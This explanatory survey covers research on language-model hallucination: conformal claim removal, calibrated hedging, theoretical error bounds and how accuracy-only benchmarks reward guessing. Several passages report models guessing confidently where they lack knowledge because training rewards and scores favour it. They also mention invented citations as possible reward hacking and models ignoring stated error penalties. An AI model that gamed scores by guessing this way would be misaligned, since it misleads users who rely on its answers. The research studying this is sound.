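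On dates, training raised the average score, multiplied by 100, from −24 to 30 for Ministral 3 3B and from 20 to 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. A much simpler rule, cutting all of Ministral's exact dates back to the year, raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so more than half of its wrong answers had the right year. The rule raised its score to 15, half the score it reached with training. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest model, the rule did better than training (30 against 16), although the researchers chose the year as the cutoff with hindsight. Training also slightly lowered Gemma's score on places, and on other kinds of question it often replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

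### Removing claims until a target holds

A biography contains many claims, and a system can delete the doubtful ones and keep the rest. Fewer claims mean fewer chances of a contradiction, but somebody has to decide how doubtful is too doubtful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff using a small number of checked examples. The aim is for at least a share 1 − α of the answers to contain no false claims at all. Their procedure has five steps:

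1. GPT-4 answers n calibration questions and splits each answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of them that support the claim.
3. People check the claims. For each answer, the researchers find r, the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims, both at that cutoff and at any higher one.
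4. They sort the n values of r from lowest to highest. The value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, becomes the cutoff for new questions.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below the cutoff, and GPT-4 merges the rest into prose.

Suppose an answer has true claims that score 5, 4 and 1, and a false claim that scores 2. The lowest cutoff that removes the false claim is 3, which also removes the true claim that scored 1.

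With 49 calibration questions and a target of 80%, the cutoff is the 40th value. A new question has its own r, which nobody knows. If the 50 questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new r is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 50. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance of being at or below the cutoff, in which case every remaining claim is true. In general,

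1 − α ≤ P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound holds even if the confidence scores are random, because the system could delete nearly everything, and an empty answer contains no false claims. In practice, the important measure is how much the system has to delete to reach the target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested a system that removes claims from a model's answers, using 50 questions from each of three sets. About a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies had no false claims, and raising that share to about 80% required removing roughly half of the claims. On real Google queries, raising the share of answers with no false claims from 78% to 93% required removing about a quarter of the claims. On math problems, a gain of about 15 percentage points required removing only about 10%. The system removed the date of birth from the biography of the journalist Michael Valpy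 but kept most of his career. It removed every claim from the biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, an athlete, and recommended a search engine instead.

The guarantee is an average over questions. A system could meet an 80% target if 95% of its answers about famous people were free of errors but only 65% of its answers about obscure people were. Someone who asked only about obscure people would then find errors in 35% of the answers, well above the 20% that the target allows.

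The guarantee can also fail if conditions change after calibration. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) gives the examples of users phrasing questions differently and developers replacing the model that writes the answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, show that exchangeability can break even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. They varied the sampling randomness and numerical precision of eight models on four tests with fixed lists of possible answers. They found that evaluations that kept these settings unchanged could substantially overstate how often the system's answer sets would contain the right answer in use.

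Deleting one step of a math solution can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method so that the claims it keeps are coherent as well as factual.

Deleting a doubtful claim also removes any part of it that was correct. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, make doubtful claims less specific instead. The model rates its confidence in each claim and writes a series of increasingly vague versions of any claim that falls below a cutoff. It rates those versions too and keeps the most specific one above the cutoff, or drops the claim if there is none.

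For example, Google's Bard chatbot wrongly said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without "very first". Across five models and two sets of long answers, weakening claims gave a better tradeoff between errors and information kept than deleting them, with an area under the risk–coverage curve up to 36% smaller.

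### Confidence in words

A hedge keeps the detail and warns the reader that it may be wrong. A reliable hedge would also make it less of a problem to choose one penalty for every user, because the model wouldn't need information about who is asking. If an answer is labeled as having a 20% chance of being right, the person trying to remember a film title, whose threshold was 9%, can use it, while the nurse, whose threshold was 99.9%, can ignore it.

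*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated predictions from what it writes.

They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two steps. First, they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to write such summaries directly. Second, they used reinforcement learning. A model standing in for the reader used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and Llama's reward was essentially the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer. This punishes confident mistakes heavily, since a probability of 0.5 on the right answer gives a reward of about −0.7, while 0.01 gives about −4.6.

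The table compares the result with a version of Llama trained only to be correct. Calibration error is the average gap between readers' confidence and their accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence. The readers were people in the first row and language models in the other rows.

| Test | Accuracy, trained to be correct | Accuracy, trained for calibration | Calibration error, trained to be correct | Calibration error, trained for calibration |
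|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.6% | 60.1% | 40.4 points | 11.6 points |
| SciQ (science) | 56.1% | 56.9% | 43.9 points | 21.3 points |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 38.9% | 62.0 points | 34.2 points |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 60.1 points | 26.6 points |

The comparison favors the calibrated model because the other model didn't hedge its claims. Readers treated those claims as certain, so the other model's calibration error equals its error rate, and almost any sensible hedging would have lowered that calibration error. But the hedging didn't reduce accuracy. The calibrated model was even more accurate on biographies, which Band and colleagues attribute to its vaguer claims. It was trained on trivia, and its confidence was much less reliable on other subjects. On biographies, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 27 points.

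Many of its hedges were percentages, which are easy to interpret. Band and colleagues leave open how closely people's interpretation of vaguer phrases matches a model's, so it is less certain how useful "I think" is in the reply about Bils.

### Hedging everything

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. "I think it was March 22, 1958" would not count, even if the date is wrong. But a model could then avoid all hallucinations by hedging every answer, without being right any more often.

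They agree that hedging every answer equally would be useless. They want a hedge to reflect the model's internal uncertainty about that particular answer, so that "I am uncertain" means the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again.

Evaluators can also check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Suppose the invented model answers all 100 questions but hedges on the 40 it is unsure about. Then 80% of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the others, so the hedges are informative. If it hedges on all 100, 38% of the answers are wrong, and users can't tell from the hedges which ones to doubt.

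Calibration error doesn't detect this problem, because stating 62% confidence every time is as well calibrated as stating 90% on the 60 easier questions and 20% on the rest. A logarithmic score does detect it. An answer given with confidence c scores ln c if it is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, so always stating 62% averages −0.66, while varying the confidence averages −0.40, which is better.

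Such scoring answers the objection about uniform hedging, but hedging can't flag errors that a model makes with high confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. Hedged errors can also still do harm, even if a new definition no longer counts them as hallucinations. A nurse who follows a hedged but incorrect answer about a dose still gives the wrong dose, so a medical benchmark should probably penalize hedged errors, even if less than confident ones.

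## Whether errors can be avoided only by answering less

A model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything. It could also answer a few questions without risking an error. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and answers "I don't know" to anything else. Several mathematical results bear on the harder question of whether a model can make fewer errors without giving up correct answers.

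### Writing true statements and recognizing them

In the best-known result, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, can't write valid statements much more reliably than it can tell them from errors.

The analysis divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. It assumes that the training text follows a distribution p and contains no errors. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its generative error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

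They then use the model as a judge. Half of the judge's test cases come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E. The judge calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of cases it gets wrong is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a narrow measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text.

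The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately:

- The judge accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must write it with a probability above 1/|E|, or the judge would have rejected it. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- The judge rejects a valid statement. If such statements make up a share m of the training text, they add m/2 to err_iiv. The model must give at least m − δ of its probability to statements at or below the cutoff. Valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least m − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

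For example, suppose the training distribution covers the birthdays of 100 people equally often. A base model has learned 80 of them and spreads its probability for the other 20 people evenly over 365 dates. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 possible errors. The model's error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%. When used as a judge, the model rejects every date for the 20 people, because each has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the cutoff. Its only mistakes are the 20 correct dates it rejects, which make up 10% of the test. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%.

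Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it rewards a model for giving real text a high probability. If the statements above the cutoff had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions.

### Birthdays that appear once

The theorem doesn't specify how many facts a base model can't judge. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already estimated this from the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues extended that result to cover questions and abstentions.

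Suppose 1,000 training examples each give someone's birthday, and 200 of those people appear only once. If we hide one example at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person. So a new example should also be about an unseen person roughly 20% of the time. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples about people who appear only once, here 20%, is called the singleton rate, sr.

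An unseen person's birthday could be any date, and nothing in the training data helps. Kalai and colleagues point out that we could just as well imagine someone picking the correct date after training has finished. On these people the judge does no better than a coin flip on average, so err_iiv is at least about half the unseen share, and doubling it gives the whole share. With at least 99% probability,

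err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about half a point. The third term matters more. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. "At least about 20%" is therefore right only for very large training sets.

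Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that comes very close to the bound and remembers every birthday it has seen, even once. All its errors are about people who never appeared in the training data, so the bound does not imply that models get once-mentioned birthdays wrong. The number of people who appear once only indicates how many are missing.

The result covers arbitrary facts, where knowing one answer doesn't help with another. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of publications, which usually appear many times in training data. Models have still invented many publications, so something else must cause those errors, perhaps limited capacity to store facts.

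Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements didn't reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound.

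### How abstaining escapes the bound

Suppose the model in the example says "I don't know" about the 20 people whose birthdays it lacks. It now makes no errors, but it is no better at recognizing their birthdays, so 2 × err_iiv is still 20%. δ is now also 20%, because the model gives 20% of its probability to admissions of ignorance that the training text doesn't contain. This cancels the first term, so the bound no longer implies any errors.

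This model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, since it is certain of 80 birthdays and right about all of them. It is miscalibrated only as an imitator of its training text. Adding "I don't know" to that text wouldn't solve the problem. A calibrated base model would learn how often the writers admitted ignorance about each kind of question, which has little to do with the gaps in its own knowledge.

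Post-training can stop a model from imitating its pretraining text, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for the assistants people use. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

Giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid errors, because a badly calibrated model can still make up birthdays. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) say that a model innovates when it produces statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates at all will almost certainly produce some false statements, and it can avoid them entirely only by sticking to statements from its training data. The assumption of equal likelihood suits unseen birthdays, but not sums, which a model can work out.

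Miao and Kearns also made models less calibrated on purpose. Late in the training of the language model T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slightly with ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition made false statements more common, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

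The T5 model didn't abstain more. Miao and Kearns think it wrote more often about facts it had learned well, and they warn that such a model may favor the repeated facts. If so, it made fewer errors partly by covering a narrower range of facts. Separate theoretical work addresses this loss of coverage.

### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat generation as a game between an adversary and a generator, who both have a list of candidate languages. A "language" is any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language from the list and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the generator must produce a new string from the same language, but it never learns whether its earlier outputs were valid. It succeeds if it makes no errors after some finite time.

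"Language Generation in the Limit" proved that a single algorithm can eventually produce only valid new strings for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one. The algorithm keeps moving to narrower languages that still fit the examples, which keeps its outputs valid but can leave it producing only a tiny part of the true language. The paper left open whether a generator could be both valid and broad.

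A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difficulty. Suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upward, and the examples so far are 3, −5 and 10. Numbers above −5 are safe because they belong to every language that fits these examples. But if the language is all the integers, a generator that produces only those numbers misses everything below −5. If it also produces −6, it makes an error if the language starts at −5.

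An adversary can exploit this forever. It lists numbers from −5 upward until the generator excludes −6, which the generator must eventually do because the language might start at −5. The adversary then reveals −6 and does the same with −7, and so on. It ends up listing all the integers, while the generator keeps excluding valid ones.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version. They define breadth as the ability to produce every valid string that hasn't appeared in the training data. For most interesting lists of candidates, no generator in a broad class, which includes models that write one token at a time, can both achieve breadth and avoid invalid strings. This holds even when the examples are random instead of chosen by an adversary.

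The conflict is much milder when full breadth is not required. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure the share of the language that a generator produces over the whole game. The cautious generator of integers can do well by this measure because it can go back and fill in gaps as the adversary reveals lower numbers. The paper gives an algorithm that always covers at least a fixed positive share of the language while making only finitely many errors.

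They later raised that share to one half, the best possible guarantee. The limit comes from the adversary, not from avoiding errors. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) explain in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator gets to them, even if the generator knows the language. When they require good coverage in every large region, so that a generator can't neglect a whole topic, the guarantee can fall below one half, in some cases to zero.

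Permitting errors doesn't always increase breadth either. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) construct a collection of languages for which a generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee only a zero share of the language, and allowing errors at any rate doesn't raise that guarantee. In contrast, *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that occasional errors make breadth possible when the generator must achieve it on time.

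These results apply only loosely to question answering. Breadth measures how many different valid outputs a generator can produce without being asked for a particular one, whereas a user asks a specific question and usually wants one answer. A model could cover half of all true statements and still lack the one the user needs. The game also allows any number of early errors, as long as they eventually stop.

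The generator in the game also never sees examples labeled as wrong, though developers can give models such examples in post-training. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator that sees invalid strings as well as valid ones can achieve both validity and full breadth for any countable list of languages. In the integer game, learning that −6 is invalid would be enough to show that the language starts at −5.

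### How many correct answers an avoided error costs

A simpler argument applies directly to question answering. Suppose a model has a probability q of being right on each of a group of questions, and can't tell which of its answers in the group are right. Skipping the group avoids

(1 − q)/q

errors for each correct answer lost. If its knowledge is fixed, the model can therefore reduce errors by abstaining only at the cost of some correct answers, unless it can identify answers that are certain to be wrong.

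The number of correct answers a model loses by abstaining varies widely, from one per error avoided for coin flips on yes/no questions, to one per four errors for the invented model's 40 hard questions, to one per 364 for unseen birthdays. Abstaining on the facts behind the singleton bound therefore loses almost no correct answers.

Kalai and colleagues measured the tradeoff between errors and coverage for four models on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The error rates below are calculated from their rounded scores.

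| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check | Errors avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 2 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 4 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 3 |

This is a cleaner measurement than a comparison between different models, because the check only removes answers and can't add knowledge. All four models lost correct answers, as the simple argument predicts. The check was still much better than skipping questions at random, which would have avoided about 0.4 errors per correct answer lost for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.9 for GPT-5. Gemini had the worst ratio of the four, partly because it started with the most correct answers, so more of the answers the check could remove were right.

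Differences between models don't have to follow these ratios. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama abstained more, apparently without giving up acceptable answers relative to Gemma. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro and gave only slightly fewer correct answers.

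A model can make fewer errors without answering less by learning more facts or reasoning better. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted one D. Kalai and Vempala suggest having models consult a database of facts, which could help even if it contained only facts from the training data.

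In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers programs that answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" about whether mathematical statements are true. In sufficiently rich theories, no program that always gives one of these replies can correctly answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. However much information it stores, such a program can avoid errors only by abstaining on some statements that have a proof or a disproof. This is a worst-case result, and Imamura notes that it doesn't estimate how often real models err. It also doesn't apply to a finite list of birthdays, which a model could in principle memorize or look up.

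## Whether accuracy-based benchmarks teach models to guess

A model that lacks someone's birthday can say "I don't know", and developers can use post-training to teach it to. Yet most leading models still attempt many questions that they get wrong. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks. Their argument appeared in a September 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026, and it has four steps:

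1. Most influential benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. They counted this in a survey of ten benchmarks.
2. On such a benchmark, the best guess always has a higher expected score than an abstention. They proved this.
3. Developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores. They mostly assume this, though some evidence supports it.
4. Models therefore keep guessing. They infer this and did not test it directly.

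### The survey of ten benchmarks

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a single test. Together, the four leaderboards use ten benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for answering "I don't know".

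| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the reference exactly | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | A final answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as using no commas | None |
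| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A good rating from a judge model, out of 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Its scoring instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

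Ten is a small sample, and HELM as a whole includes hundreds of tests, some of which reward admitting ignorance. One, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But developers care about these ten tests. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of four other well-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) rewards abstaining.

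A bigger weakness is that few of the ten benchmarks test recall of obscure facts. SWE-bench tests fixing software, IFEval tests following instructions, and several others test math or reasoning. Training a model to always submit a patch doesn't necessarily teach it to make up birthdays. The argument holds only if the habit of guessing carries over from one kind of task to another, which the survey can't show.

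### How much a guess is worth

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Suppose a question has a finite number of possible answers and at least one is correct. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to each answer being correct, they must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores 0. The same is true of a model that can search the web, because guessing still has the higher expected score if the search finds nothing.

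How much guessing raises a model's score depends on the type of question. Blind guessing scores an average of 25 points per 100 questions on a four-option test, but only about 0.3 when the questions ask for people's birthdays. The incentive to guess is therefore strong on multiple-choice tests and very weak for the arbitrary facts that models are most likely to make up.

SimpleQA is somewhere in between. In the SimpleQA figures in the first section, the newer of two small OpenAI models had slightly lower accuracy than the other, o4-mini, and made far fewer errors, but it wasn't clear how much of this came from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues have since tested GPT-5 mini and o4-mini with the question alone and with an added instruction to make a best guess.

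| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, but when both models guess, GPT-5 mini is ahead by 1.6 points. So GPT-5 mini seems able to answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, and it scored lower in the first case because it abstained.

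The instruction raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, which is almost ten more errors for each extra correct answer. This helps a user only if an error does less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good. On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, it is a clear improvement.

### Whether developers follow the scores

According to Kalai and colleagues, developers in effect optimize benchmark scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have probably seen this happen. They don't document any particular decision, but they do point to how companies advertise their models. Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to test whether models "know what they know", and their ideal model would leave a question blank when it wasn't confident. Google still used SimpleQA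 accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3.

Developers evidently will sometimes give up some accuracy for fewer errors, which is also evidence against a strong version of this step. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it had lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini, and then used the comparison to argue that accuracy is a poor measure. Google released Gemini 4 Argon with lower accuracy on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

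Scoring can also affect a model more directly, through its training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers usually give a correct answer a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the same rule most of the ten benchmarks use. To test the effect of changing this rule, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer and kept the other settings nearly identical.

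With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. This is good evidence that a scoring rule used in training can cause guessing.

The experiment also supports an objection to the argument about benchmarks, because developers can train on any reward they like, whatever the leaderboards measure. The likely reply is that their models would then rank lower. Accuracy was about 84% without the penalty and 78% with it, so the model that made many more errors would rank higher on accuracy.

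Kalai and colleagues sometimes blur the difference between testing models and training them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. In a talk about the work, co-author Santosh Vempala went further and said that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as errors. That is true of the usual reward for math problems, but a survey of public benchmarks doesn't establish how companies reward answers to factual questions.

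*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related problem that a model might invent a citation either because its training rewarded answering or because it can't retrieve the right one. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. Researchers could try to do so by training a model once, choosing one version by accuracy and another by a score that penalizes errors, and comparing how often the two versions abstain on new questions.

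### A check that reduces errors and accuracy

The main experiment tests whether the usual scores would encourage a developer to use a simple method for reducing hallucinations.

They chose the consistency check, which withholds an answer when a model's two attempts at a question disagree. The check works to the extent that a model repeats its answer when it knows a fact and changes it when it is guessing. It can't catch a mistake the model makes both times.

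In February 2026, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. For the results without the check, they averaged the same two answers that the check compares, so luck in sampling matters less. (There is some doubt about one of the models. The instructions for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, with the same total cost of $2,778.56.)

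The check reduced errors by about two-thirds for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but lowered the accuracy of all four. The error rate is a model's score with no penalty minus its score with a penalty of 1 per error. For Gemini 3 Pro without the check, that is 71 − 43, or 28%. The check is worth using for GPT-5 if the harm of an error is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a correct answer, and for Gemini 3 Pro if it is more than about half.

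Many users would accept that tradeoff, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for every model. The experiment therefore shows that judging models by accuracy alone discourages a useful fix, though not that any company has rejected one for this reason.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score errors and abstentions. They call a question "open rubric" if it includes this information and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. Their experiment added a sentence offering partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

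Giving credit t for abstaining is equivalent to the error penalties used so far. If s is the score with that credit, the score with a penalty is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

When t is 0.75, a correct answer still earns 1, but the score for abstaining falls from 0.75 to 0 and the score for an error falls from 0 to −3. When there is no penalty, the added sentence is instead an instruction to make a best guess.

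The table shows each model's score without the check, then with it. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

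When the prompt states how answers are scored, the check improves every score, including plain accuracy, so a developer would have no reason to leave it out.

The gains in accuracy come from how the model uses the check when there is no penalty. It picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, whereas withholding answers can't raise accuracy. A developer could use the same method on an ordinary leaderboard. The advantage of an open rubric is that a single system can guess on a test that rewards guessing and abstain on one that doesn't, so its ability to abstain no longer lowers its accuracy.

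Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rises most when the models are told to guess. With the question alone, it left about 33% of the questions blank, compared with 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The instruction to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, while Gemini's stayed at 71%. About a quarter of Gemini's original 34-point lead therefore came from Claude's caution rather than a difference in what the models could answer. If Claude answered every question when told to guess, it gave 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than it did without the instruction, and about 24 more wrong ones.

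Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the check, by between 3 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 20 points (Grok 4). But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than a program that always replied "I don't know". This is a sign of overconfidence, since a model with accurate estimates of its chances of being right could avoid a negative average by abstaining.

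If we applied a penalty of 3 to the answers the models gave without any stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro would score −13, Claude Opus 4.5 −53, GPT-5 −83 and Grok 4 −92. With the check, Gemini would score 34 and GPT-5 about 0, while Claude and Grok would still have negative scores.

### Changing existing tests

Kalai and colleagues want to add open rubrics to tests that developers already use, such as SWE-bench, instead of creating more hallucination tests. They compare hallucination with chatbots' habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". One new test could fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests, but abstaining lowers its scores on most of them, so a single hallucination test would have to outweigh them all. Kalai and colleagues also quote the 2025 AI Index, Stanford's annual report on the field, which found that hallucination tests had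 "struggled to gain traction".

Penalizing wrong answers has a precedent in exams for people, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The instructions state the penalty, so students can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

An open rubric measures something useful only if models can adjust to it. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models did so to some extent, abstaining more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. Other researchers found that models adjusted much less.

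Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models on grade-school math, medical questions and graduate-level science, with stated penalties for wrong answers of 1, 5, 25 and 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that abstention stayed low as penalties rose, and that telling models to base the decision to answer on their uncertainty made a negligible difference.

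The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, where a model may be able to detect that it lacks the answer. A model can always attempt a math problem, and plausible reasoning might hide that the answer is wrong. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has run the same models on both kinds of question with the same prompt wording.

The wording of the prompt affects how often models abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of small open models with the rule from the *Nature* paper. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than 1 percentage point, when it should have increased it.

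These models failed to apply a threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. In one test, the prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was correct, and the model only had to compare it with the threshold to decide whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Small models may be worse at this than the four in the *Nature* experiment, but the result is a reason to read open-rubric scores with caution, since a model might abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, without weighing the penalty.

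None of this refutes the proposal, which is meant to change what developers train for. If existing models already followed stated penalties well, there would be less need for it. Rewriting the prompts of popular tests would therefore mainly change the rankings at first, and models would guess less only after developers changed their training.

### When the user states no penalty

Real users rarely tell a model how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use in this respect. A developer could train a model to follow scoring rules on tests but leave it guessing in every other conversation. This is a realistic worry because a single line about abstaining has a large effect.

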